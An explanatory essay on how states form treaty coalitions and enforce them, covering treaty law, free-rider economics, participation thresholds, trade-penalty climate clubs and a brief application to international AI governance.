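# How coalitions of states form, grow and enforce rules on new technologies

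## How treaties bind states without a world government

There is no world parliament to pass laws or world police force to enforce them, so governments that want to control a dangerous or disruptive technology beyond their own borders have to do it by agreement. They use treaties, which are written agreements between states under international law. On many subjects they have built treaty networks, which are sets of treaties, agreements and bodies that link overlapping groups of states. Such networks cover nuclear and chemical weapons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, trade, banking and shipping. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the newest subjects.

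The networks vary widely in strength. Some include nearly every state but require almost nothing of them, while a few can authorise penalties that make a great power back down. The difference depends partly on what states legally owe each other, and partly on whether a government gains by joining and by keeping its word.

### Consent, from signature to withdrawal

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT)* (1969), a treaty in force since 1980, contains most of the rules about treaties. These rules are based on consent, so a treaty creates no duties for an outside state unless that state accepts them in writing. The main exception is that a treaty rule can come to bind outside states if states generally recognise it as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of their practice. For example, the United States signed the VCLT in 1970 and the Senate never approved it, but according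 to a State Department statement in Open Casebook, the American government regards many of its provisions as customary law.

Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. A government first signs, which shows support for the text but does not normally commit the state to carry it out. It then ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal document of consent. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the gap gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Even before ratifying, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. A state that did not sign can accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

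A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that it will not apply some provision or will apply it only in altered form. Some treaties forbid reservations, and the Vienna Convention rules out any that contradict a treaty's object and purpose. An accepted reservation also reduces what the other parties owe the reserving state to the same extent.

A state that ratifies a treaty is not bound by it until the treaty enters into force. If the treaty doesn't specify when that happens, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Most large treaties therefore include a minimum participation clause, which brings the treaty into force once a set number or share of states has joined. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties required thirty-five states. Once a treaty is in force, the states that have consented to it are called parties, and all others are non-parties.

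A treaty's threshold for entry into force can cripple it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states, which in effect gives each a veto. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 178 ratifications, but the treaty is still not in force. Nine of the 44 are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026): the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Russia did so in 2023 to mirror the American position, but the Arms Control Association notes that as a signatory it still may not act against the treaty's purpose. This rule restrains signatories somewhat, though nobody designed it to sustain a treaty for thirty years.

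Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it. They can withdraw on the terms the treaty sets, or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention allows it only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that rejects an amendment remains bound by the old text. A coalition that wants stricter rules therefore has to persuade its existing members to accept them.

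A treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. The article on force does not mention economic pressure, which leaves room for the trade restrictions many coalitions use. When a party commits a material breach, the default legal remedy is for the other parties to stop meeting their own obligations. If they are unanimous, they may suspend or end the treaty, either toward the offender or altogether. A party that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty toward the offender on its own.

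### Hard and soft commitments

An international text is a treaty if the states meant it to create legal rights and duties. Many texts are not treaties, and the title is a poor guide. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty, as the United Nations guide notes, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development states aspirations. An informal group such as the Group of 7, a club of large industrial democracies, is even less like a treaty, because governments meet and coordinate there without taking on legal duties.

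Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, replaced the simple division between law and politics with three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the states that accept it. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules. Each can vary without the others. Their coding, from 2000, includes these cases:

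| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| 1985 convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security in Europe | Low | High | Low |
| World Bank | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

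Hardening means moving up these scales, from loose promises to precise, binding duties that an institution can check and enforce. The ozone rules hardened quickly, with states adding the detailed limits of the Montreal Protocol two years after the vague 1985 convention.

Precise wording matters more in treaties than in national law. A national court can work out what a phrase like "due care" requires, case by case. Most treaties have no such court, so each state interprets the rules that govern its own conduct. For example, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but it is hard to say what would violate that commitment. Vague wording is less of a problem where a strong institution can fill in the details. The European Economic Community's original competition rules were mostly quite imprecise, but European courts and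 regulators built a detailed body of law on them.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left states' compliance out of the three scales so that researchers could ask whether harder law produces more of it. They also declined to say that harder law is better, since a soft arrangement may suit states that disagree or guard their independence closely.

The definition also leaves out central enforcement, because almost no international institution would meet that requirement. The United Nations Security Council has occasionally come close, as when it imposed weapons inspections and compensation payments on Iraq. More often, states rely on self-help. An injured state may withdraw a trade concession or suspend aid, but its response must be proportionate. Whether self-help deters violations depends on what the injured state can withhold.

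### Public goods and free riders

Suppose ten states share a lake. Each state can treat its sewage for 3 million a year, which makes the water cleaner by an amount worth 1 million a year to every state on the lake, including itself. Clean water is a public good, meaning that no state can keep another from enjoying it and one state's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. If all ten states treat their sewage, each gains 10 million and pays 3 million, for a net gain of 7 million. If none does, each gains nothing. But if only nine do, the tenth gains 9 million and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a state is 2 million better off if it doesn't treat its sewage. This is called free riding, which means enjoying the benefits of others' efforts without sharing the cost.

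States can still free ride once a treaty exists, by staying out of it. *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad's lecture notes on environmental agreements, treats joining as a contribution to a public good, because members restrain themselves and outsiders share the benefit. In the notes' model, *C* is the harm that one unit of pollution does to each state, and *b* measures how fast the cost of cutting back rises as the cuts deepen. A state acting alone reduces its consumption by *C/b*, since it considers only the harm to itself. Each member of a coalition of *m* states reduces its consumption by *mC/b*, since members also consider the harm to one another. The best outcome for all *n* states together is a cut of *nC/b* each, so with ten states, a state acting alone makes a tenth of the ideal cut. When a coalition forms, outsiders still cut only *C/b* while they benefit from the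 members' larger cuts.

By this logic, large environmental treaties should be rare or achieve little, yet the average one has 25 member countries. Harstad calls this puzzle the "Paradox of International Agreements", a name taken from the economists Kolstad and Toman.

Purely voluntary targets have done about as badly as the theory predicts. After a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut at home. None did, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), and global emissions had risen 32 per cent by 2004.

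In a variant of the lake example, the states that treat their sewage also open their fish markets to one another and close them to everyone else. If that access is worth 4 million to a state when the other nine are members, the tenth state gets 9 million outside the treaty and 11 million inside, so it joins. Market access is an excludable benefit, a gain from a treaty that members can deny to non-members. It attracts the tenth state only if the nine would actually turn its fish away and there are enough of them for their market to matter.

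The example also shows why the usual remedy for breach is weak for public goods. If one state cheats and the other nine retaliate by dumping their own sewage, they hurt the cheat, but each also loses a net gain of 6 million. Carrying out a threat to close their markets to the cheat alone would cost them much less.

### Three things a treaty has to do at once

Barrett, an economist, argued that an effective climate treaty must get states to join, get those that join to comply, and do both while asking for something substantial. The third requirement makes the first two difficult. The same reasoning applies to other public goods.

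A treaty can easily achieve any two of three goals: wide membership, full compliance and demanding rules. It can get wide membership and full compliance by asking for little. By 2008 all but four states had joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and compliance was perfect because the convention did not require anyone to reduce emissions. A treaty can get compliance with demanding rules by admitting only the few states that already want them, but the states outside it go on as before or get worse. When some countries restrict carbon, carbon-intensive industry shifts to the rest, and emissions there go up. A treaty can also combine wide membership with demanding rules by attaching no consequences to breaking them, but states may then break them. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its cap under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose limits Barrett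 considered too modest.

Barrett's example of an agreement that works is the WTO. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The European Union complained, and a WTO panel and then an appeals panel ruled against the tariffs. The United States kept them anyway. WTO rules then allowed the EU to respond with tariffs, and it chose politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. In December 2003, shortly before the EU tariffs were due to start, President George W. Bush lifted the American ones. Neither side ever considered leaving the WTO, which Barrett attributes to the low trade barriers that members enjoy and could deny to outsiders. Barrett thinks the slowness of the system is probably why the United States found it worth breaking the rules.

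Scholars disagree about how much treaties depend on enforcement, according to Abbott and colleagues. Chayes and Chayes, among others, emphasise central management of a treaty over enforcement, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom think enforcement matters and that states supply it themselves. High compliance rates, even the climate convention's perfect one, cannot settle the disagreement, because states may comply simply because a treaty asks little of them. Treaties that require sacrifices states would otherwise have avoided provide better evidence.

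### The same problem in AI

Limits on AI would run into the same incentives. The harm from a dangerous system can cross borders, because people can copy software or use it from anywhere. The revenue or military strength gained by building a more capable system first goes largely to the developer and its government. A state that slows down alone therefore bears most of the loss from its caution but receives only part of the added safety, much like the state that treats its sewage.

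Unlike the lake, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, depends on key inputs that few states hold. These systems need large amounts of computing power, and the specialised chips that provide it come from a small number of suppliers. That could make agreement easier, since fewer governments have to take part and a group can deny access to chips. It also means that a single major holdout could defeat the agreement's purpose, however many other states join.

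The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, has so far tested little of this. It opened for signature in September 2024 and aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have all signed. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the EU had deposited one, according to the Hungarian news article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep"; Portfolio, 2026). The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing, and the wording is broad enough that they don't have to change anything at home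 immediately. If the convention enters into force, a conference of its parties will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out, but will have no power to judge or punish them.

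## How a founding group holds together

A coalition usually begins with a few governments that accept limits before most others do. Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). They borrowed these tests from work on business cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues in 1983. A stable coalition can still be too small to do much good.

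### Ten equal states

Suppose ten equal states can each restrain some harmful activity or carry on as before. A state that restrains it gives up 5 and provides a benefit of 2 to every state, including itself. A state acting alone would end up 3 worse off, so no state acts alone. States that decide as a group count the benefit to every member, so a group of *k* states restrains the activity only if 2*k* is at least 5. In a group of two, each state would give up 5 and gain 4, so the group needs at least three members, who would each gain 6.

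| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | (none left) |

Three states form a stable group. If one left, the other two would stop restraining themselves, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 1. A fourth state would get 3 by joining and 6 by staying out, since the three would keep restraining themselves either way. The ten states together gain 45 from this arrangement, compared with 150, or 15 each, if all of them joined.

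Outsiders do much better than members here, so every state would rather be one of the seven free riders. If governments decide one after another, the first seven refuse and the last three form the group because nobody else is left to do it. A government can therefore gain by refusing early.

This example uses the model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), in which the size of the stable group is roughly the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each state, rounded up. A higher cost therefore produces a larger coalition. If restraint cost 19 instead of 5, nine states would not go ahead, since each would bear a cost of 19 for a benefit of 18. Cooperation would then need all ten states, so all ten would join, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concluded that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from cooperating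 is small.

The gain from cooperating is what a treaty adds to what states would do anyway, so it can be small even when the problem is serious. Barrett considered the ozone layer such a case. A ban on the chemicals that damage it was worth so much to each industrial country that each would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries that had not joined.

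Barrett (1994) had reached a similar conclusion a few years earlier in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, using two models of agreements that no third party can enforce. In both models, when many countries shared the resource, a treaty could improve little on what they would do without one.

### Punishments that hurt the punishers

States deal with each other year after year, so each can threaten to stop cooperating if another does. A standard result in game theory is that such threats can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, if the players are patient and meet indefinitely. Barrett objected that governments can also renegotiate, so a threat deters nobody if those who made it would prefer to drop it when it had to be carried out.

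Suppose all ten states are restraining themselves and one cheats for a year. The agreed punishment is that the cheat returns to restraint while the other nine abandon it for a year. As on the lake, retaliation would hurt the nine too. Each would get 2 that year by punishing and 15 by forgiving, so they would forgive, and the cheat can predict this. With only three states, the other two would each get 2 by punishing and 1 by forgiving, so they would punish. The limit on the size of a fully cooperating group is the same as when states choose only once.

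This bears on the dispute between scholars who stress managing treaties and those who stress enforcing them. Even if states keep every promise they make in a treaty, as Barrett assumed for the sake of argument, the coalition in the example would have only three members, because nothing obliges the others to join. The worst a member can do by cheating is what it would do after leaving, so a treaty that deters states from leaving will also deter them from cheating. On this view, founders should worry more about states outside the treaty than about members that cheat.

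### Models with larger coalitions

Many real treaties have far more than three members, and economists have looked for the assumptions that keep the number so low in theory. One concerns the cost of cutting pollution. In many models, each extra unit costs more to cut than the one before. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, proved that the stable coalition never exceeds three members if the benefits of cuts rise in a straight line and the cost of an extra unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. The pollution model in Harstad's lecture notes meets both conditions. (The proof covers states that would each make some cut on their own, unlike the ten in the example.) If the cost of an extra unit levels off somewhere, a coalition of any size can be stable.

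Karp and Simon split a newcomer's decision into two steps. The newcomer first cuts its emissions as much as existing members already do, which leaves it worse off. All the members then cut more deeply because they take one more state's welfare into account, and the newcomer gains more the more strongly they respond. Where countries can switch from one technology to another, such as from coal to solar power, the cost of each further cut can stay flat over some range, and one more member can then set off a much larger cut by everyone. Karp and Simon think that a mix of technologies is normal, so the prediction that few countries will join may rest on a special case. They also note that laboratory experiments have given moderate support to that prediction in the simplest version of the game.

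Another assumption is that members care about each other's welfare as much as their own. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) replaces it with a weight between 0 and 1 that the treaty requires each member to give the others' interests. A weight near 1 represents the Kyoto Protocol, with its negotiated caps on emissions. A lower weight represents the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets countries choose their own climate commitments. Coalitions tend to be larger when the weight is lower.

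The ten-state example works the same way. With a weight of one quarter, a member counts its own benefit of 2 and another 0.5 for each fellow member, so restraint seems worth 5 only once the group has seven members. If one of the seven leaves, the other six stop, so nobody leaves, and each member gets 9 instead of 1. But the six left behind would each get 7 by carrying on and 0 by stopping. The seven hold together only if everyone believes that the six would keep the low weight even though they would all gain by raising it. Barrett's approach rules out threats of this kind, so a good part of the improvement depends on whether governments can bind themselves to the low weight.

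Colombo and colleagues also modelled how their coalition changes over time. If the modelled period has a fixed end, membership grows until the agreement dissolves. Looser agreements attract more members and dissolve sooner than tight ones, but they leave the world better off in the model. In a 2007 model by Rubio and Ulph, the coalition instead shrinks as a pollutant builds up. The theory therefore doesn't show that a small founding group will generally grow by itself.

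### Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause appears to remove the incentive to stay out. Suppose the ten states agree that their treaty binds nobody until all ten have ratified it. Any one state can then stop the treaty from taking effect, so each government chooses between 15 with the treaty and 0 without it, and every state should join.

A clause that requires every state to join works only if the other nine would abandon the treaty when one state refuses. That threat is not credible, because the nine would gain 13 each by going ahead without the holdout. They would drop the clause or write a new treaty, and the holdout would get 18. With these costs and benefits, such a clause would be credible only in a world of three states or fewer.

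The threat is more believable if governments can try again later. In a model by Kovác and Schmidt (2021), which Colombo and colleagues summarise, states that sign no long-term agreement today can negotiate again tomorrow. Suppose the payoffs in the example recur every year. Nine states facing one holdout could start at once for 13 each, or wait a year in the hope of getting all ten. By waiting, each gives up 13 once. If the holdout then joins, each gains an extra 2 in every later year and is better off overall after seven years. Patient governments might actually wait. The holdout would then lose a year of free riding, so it might prefer to join at the start.

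Most treaties end up with more parties than they need to take effect. Barrett took this as a sign that minimum participation clauses usually help states coordinate and do little to deter free riding. A government can ratify early without the risk of bearing the costs alone, because its duties begin only when enough others have joined.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Signature | Entry into force | Years between |
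|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1.3 |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Adopted 1997 | February 2005 | About 7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 ratifications | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4.3 |
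| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | September 1996 | Never | 30 so far |
| High Seas Treaty (marine life) | 60 ratifications | September 2023 | January 2026 | 2.3 |

According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, recent environmental treaties have taken four years on average to go from signature to entry into force, and those about the ocean have taken twice as long.

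How long a treaty takes to enter into force depends a good deal on what its entry-into-force clause counts. If the clause counts only ratifications, no single state controls the outcome, but the treaty can take effect without the states that matter most. A clause that counts shares of the problem, like the Montreal Protocol's, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 16*, ensures that important states have joined before the treaty takes effect. It also gives those states bargaining power.

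### Kyoto and Russia's deciding vote

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average in 2008–2012, and set no caps for developing countries. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia, which accounted for 17 per cent of the industrial countries' emissions (UN News, *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*). Russia handed over its ratification on 18 November 2004. The protocol became binding on 128 parties ninety days later, according to the climate secretariat's announcement (Scoop, *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05*, 2004).

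By the time the Kyoto Protocol had enough ratifications to take effect, the remaining industrial countries had weakened it. Canada and Japan feared that polluting industry would move to countries without caps. Barrett reports that after the United States refused to join, they insisted on generous credit for carbon sinks, such as forests, as a condition for ratifying. Russia had little to lose. Its cap allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, but by 2005 its emissions were almost 29 per cent below that level, which left it with surplus emission permits. Other countries could comply by buying such surpluses, without reducing global emissions below what they would have been without the treaty.

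Europe's conditional offers had also done little to move other governments. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy that would apply only if the other members of the OECD, a group of rich countries, adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. At Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the others did the same. They refused again, and Europe settled for 8 per cent.

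Kyoto's penalty for breaking a cap was also weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to consent to its cap for that period, so it could hold out for one loose enough to cancel the penalty. Making the penalty legally binding required an amendment, which the parties had not adopted by 2008.

### The test ban's named states

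The test ban treaty's drafters went further than Kyoto's and named 44 states that must all ratify the treaty before it can take effect. These states have nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant explains in *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"). The requirement prevents the treaty from binding some nuclear powers while others stay free to test, but it also means the treaty cannot take effect until the nine listed states that have not ratified it do so, even though 144 states off the list have ratified it.

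By Barrett's logic, states that want the ban should go ahead without the holdouts where they can, and to some extent they have. Kommersant reports that a preparatory commission in Vienna has brought into service more than 90 per cent of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, although the permanent organisation cannot start full work until the treaty is in force. States have also mostly stopped testing. The Korea Times reports fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945.

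It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the treaty, since a government may have its own reasons not to test. A binding ban would also make the restraint more secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both deny.

### The High Seas Treaty's quick start

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters beyond any country's control, needed ratification by any 60 states to enter into force. UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) names Morocco and Sierra Leone as the 60th and 61st states to ratify, and neither could have held up the treaty by refusing. It had 83 parties when it entered into force 120 days later, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches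 100 parties* (2026) reports that it reached 100 on 23 September 2026.

Voting rights may have sped up ratification. The treaty's first conference, due in January 2027, will set up the treaty's institutions and operating rules, and only parties can vote there. A government that wants a say in those rules has a reason to ratify before the conference meets. China and Japan have joined, but the United States has signed without ratifying, so it can attend only as an observer.

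Membership has required little of states so far. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* lists the duties that began at once, such as assessing the environmental effects of planned activities and sharing research on marine organisms. The treaty's main tool is the protected area. When the treaty took effect, only about 1 per cent of the high seas was protected, and the parties had not decided how to monitor new areas or enforce their protection. They can approve the first new areas at their second conference at the earliest. States with large fishing fleets will face a harder choice when a protected area closes waters they use.

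### Starting small or starting wide

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that a coalition should begin with the states most willing to accept demanding rules and admit others later, once they are ready for something close to the founders' standard. Suppose ten governments favour cuts of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent, and any group of them settles on the median of its members' preferences. All ten negotiating together would agree on about 55 per cent, while the four keenest starting alone would agree on about 85 per cent. A government that favours 60 per cent would then have to accept a cut close to 85 per cent or stay out.

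In the first ten-state example, the fourth state would stay out, this year and later, because it already benefits from the three founders' restraint and would gain nothing by joining. A small founding group can therefore grow only if something changes the outsiders' choice. Their governments may come to want stricter rules, restraint may require them to give up less, or the founders may become able to penalise them, for instance by restricting trade.

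The case for starting with many members is partly about fairness. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) describes how the United States favoured open arrangements with low barriers to entry after 1945. This preference rested on a belief that bilateral and discriminatory deals gave the powerful more leverage over the weak and made conflict more likely. Small groups still cause resentment. Barrett recounts that when Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many states without a seat there were angry because they thought the subject belonged in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote.

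There is also an economic case for modest aims. Karp and Simon cite work by Barrett (2002) and by Finus and Maus (2008) in which coalitions that aim lower can achieve more than those that try to do everything at once, because more states are willing to join. The risk is that the aims stay modest, as those of the climate convention did. A treaty that begins with nearly every state gives reluctant governments a say in any later attempt to tighten it.

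The evidence favours starting small when the founders either do most of the harm or control something that outsiders need. Without one of those advantages, a small group can keep its standards high and still have little effect on the problem. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but its drafters required those countries to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Governments signed it on 16 September 1987, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, and it was in force within sixteen months.

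## When each new member makes staying out costlier

The lake states could draw in a reluctant neighbour by closing their fish markets to it. This kind of trade penalty gets stronger as a coalition grows, because each new member closes another market to the states still outside. The tipping point is the number of members at which a state still outside does better by joining. Beyond it, the coalition can grow until it includes every state.

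### Ten states that trade

In the earlier example of ten equal states, a state that restrains itself loses 5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 2. This version adds trade between every pair of states, worth 1.5 to each side. Coalition members cut their trade with every outsider, so both sides lose the 1.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, this version also assumes that members restrain themselves however few they are.

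If *n* of the other nine states are inside, a state that joins gives up 5, gains 2 for each of the *n* + 1 members and loses 1.5 for each state still outside. A state that stays out gains 2 and loses 1.5 for each of the *n* members. Both results in the table are relative to a world in which everyone trades and nobody restrains the activity.

| Other states inside | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
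|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 15 | 4.5 |

To find the tipping point in general, let *c* be the cost of restraint, *b* the benefit to each state, *g* the value of a trade link to each side and *N* the number of states. A joiner bears a net cost of *c* − *b*, because it gets back part of the value of its own restraint. It keeps its trade with the *n* members, worth *gn*, and gives up its trade with the outsiders, worth *g*(*N* − 1 − *n*). Joining therefore pays if *gn* − *g*(*N* − 1 − *n*) is at least *c* − *b*, which rearranges to:

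*n* ≥ (*c* − *b*)/(2*g*) + (*N* − 1)/2

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so a state will join only if at least six others are members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) derived the same condition in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* for states that can answer a trade penalty with one of their own.

A state does better inside the coalition only when at least six others are members. In a coalition of five, each member has only four partners and would get −2.5 by staying and 2 by leaving, so members leave, and each departure makes leaving more attractive to the rest. A coalition of seven keeps its members, who each have six partners, and attracts outsiders, who would each have seven. In a coalition of six, a member would gain by leaving and an outsider would gain by joining, so the result depends on who moves first.

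The process can therefore end with either no states or all states in the coalition. If every state joins, each gets 15, the best result for the group as a whole, and no trade is lost because no state is left outside to penalise. Without the trade penalty, the same costs and benefits supported a coalition of three.

But the ten states may never reach the tipping point. A government that has no idea what the others will do might expect half of the other nine to join, an average of 4.5. It would then expect −0.75 from joining and 2.25 from staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg showed that staying out is always the safer choice when outsiders can retaliate, because the tipping point is then more than half of the other states.

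### Stronger penalties, costlier rules and bigger members

A weak penalty disrupts trade without changing any outsider's choice. If each trade link is worth only 0.3 units, a state gets 15 by joining and 15.3 by staying out, even once the other nine have joined. Full membership holds only if each link is worth at least a third of a unit.

Very strong penalties also have a limited effect. A state needs to see five others inside the coalition before it joins, whether a trade link is worth 3 or 30. This is because a state that joins a small coalition gives up its trade with a large outside world, and it gives up more when trade is more valuable.

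Stricter rules also raise the tipping point. If a state loses 10 instead of 5 by exercising restraint, it will join only after eight others have. A coalition that demands more must therefore start with more members or impose a heavier penalty.

When states differ in size, the number of members matters less than the share of trade they control. A state joins if its trade with members is worth more than its trade with outsiders by at least the net cost of restraint, which is 3 in the example. Suppose that two of the ten states are large, and that a small state's trade is worth 5 with each large state and 0.5 with each of the seven other small states. Its total trade is worth 13.5, as before. If only the two large states are members, the small state joins, because its trade is worth 10 with members and 3.5 with outsiders. If only the seven other small states are members, it stays out, because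 those two values are reversed.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus applied this reasoning to climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015), his presidential address to the American Economic Association. He proposed that members agree on a minimum carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, which each country could reach through a tax or tradable permits. Members would also put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

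Many earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus thought such duties would do little to attract members, because most emissions don't come from making traded goods. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a duty on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A tariff on all goods gives a government a reason to cut emissions of every kind.

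Nordhaus simulated the club with a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Each region joins if membership raises its own income, after accounting for climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects of tariffs. The simulations combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, every region joined when the tariff was 2 per cent or more. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation.

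When the club aimed for a carbon price of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff failed to bring in every region, and at medium tariffs the average carbon price across the world was lower than when the club aimed for $50. A large country acting alone might find it worthwhile to set a tenth of the ideal carbon price. It would then have to raise its price from $2.50 to $25 to join a $25 club, and from $10 to $100 to join a $100 club. The cost of cutting emissions climbs steeply over that range, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. This is a serious limit, because with full membership a $25 price would cut emissions by 18 per cent and a $100 price by 72 per cent.

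The incentive to join varied widely by region. Canada joined in 88 per cent of the simulations with a tariff and the European Union in 83 per cent, but India joined in 53 per cent and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45 per cent. Nordhaus also ran the model starting with a coalition of the industrial countries that had caps under the Kyoto Protocol, with no penalty for leaving. In every run, the coalition collapsed until each country did only what was in its own interest.

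In one worked example, most of the pressure to join comes from the tariffs that members can charge outsiders. If all the other rich countries had joined a $25 club with no tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, a difference of $52.3 billion. Of that difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from charging tariffs on countries still outside. The tariff income would disappear if everyone joined, and it depends on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate.

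### How much depends on the founders

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped that assumption and let non-members raise their own trade taxes against the club. Their model uses 2014 data on 18 industries. A core group moves first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with one another and set the penalties on outsiders that serve the club best. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

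| Founders | Highest carbon price with full membership | Cut in global emissions | Share of the best achievable cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and United States | $53 a tonne | 18.6% | About 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 a tonne | 28.0% | 68% |

The EU alone could achieve about a third of the largest achievable emissions cut. Adding China to the EU and the United States as founders raises the sustainable carbon price by two-thirds, because outsiders then stand to lose access to a much larger market. But the model is built on the assumption that the founders cooperate. Persuading the EU, the United States and China to form a core is again the problem of forming a founding group, and these governments are hard to penalise.

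Carbon border taxes, which charge importers for the carbon emitted in making foreign goods, did far worse. When each country added the border taxes that served it best, global emissions fell by a further 1.3 per cent, which is 3.4 per cent of the reduction that ideal carbon pricing everywhere would add to countries' separate efforts. The taxes depend on the average emissions of a whole foreign industry, so a single firm gains almost nothing by becoming cleaner. They also do not apply to goods that never cross a border. And they reduce demand for fossil fuels, which makes fuel cheaper and encourages its use in countries that do not tax carbon.

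A trade measure such as a border tax may help the country that adopts it, but if it only evens out costs between domestic and foreign producers, it puts little pressure on other governments to change their rules. A club uses border taxes as a threat to make governments tax carbon at home, where the tax reaches every firm, and this accounts for most of the difference between the two policies.

### A threshold at the tipping point

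A minimum participation clause helps states coordinate, and it can also lead every state to join if the treaty has a trade penalty and the clause is set at the tipping point. Suppose the ten states' treaty binds nobody until seven have ratified it. Once it takes effect, every remaining state will want to join.

A holdout would also gain nothing if the others dropped the clause. If nine states went ahead without the holdout, it would get 4.5 by staying out, compared with 15 by joining. The Montreal Protocol combines its participation threshold with a ban on trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties.

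### Laboratory tests

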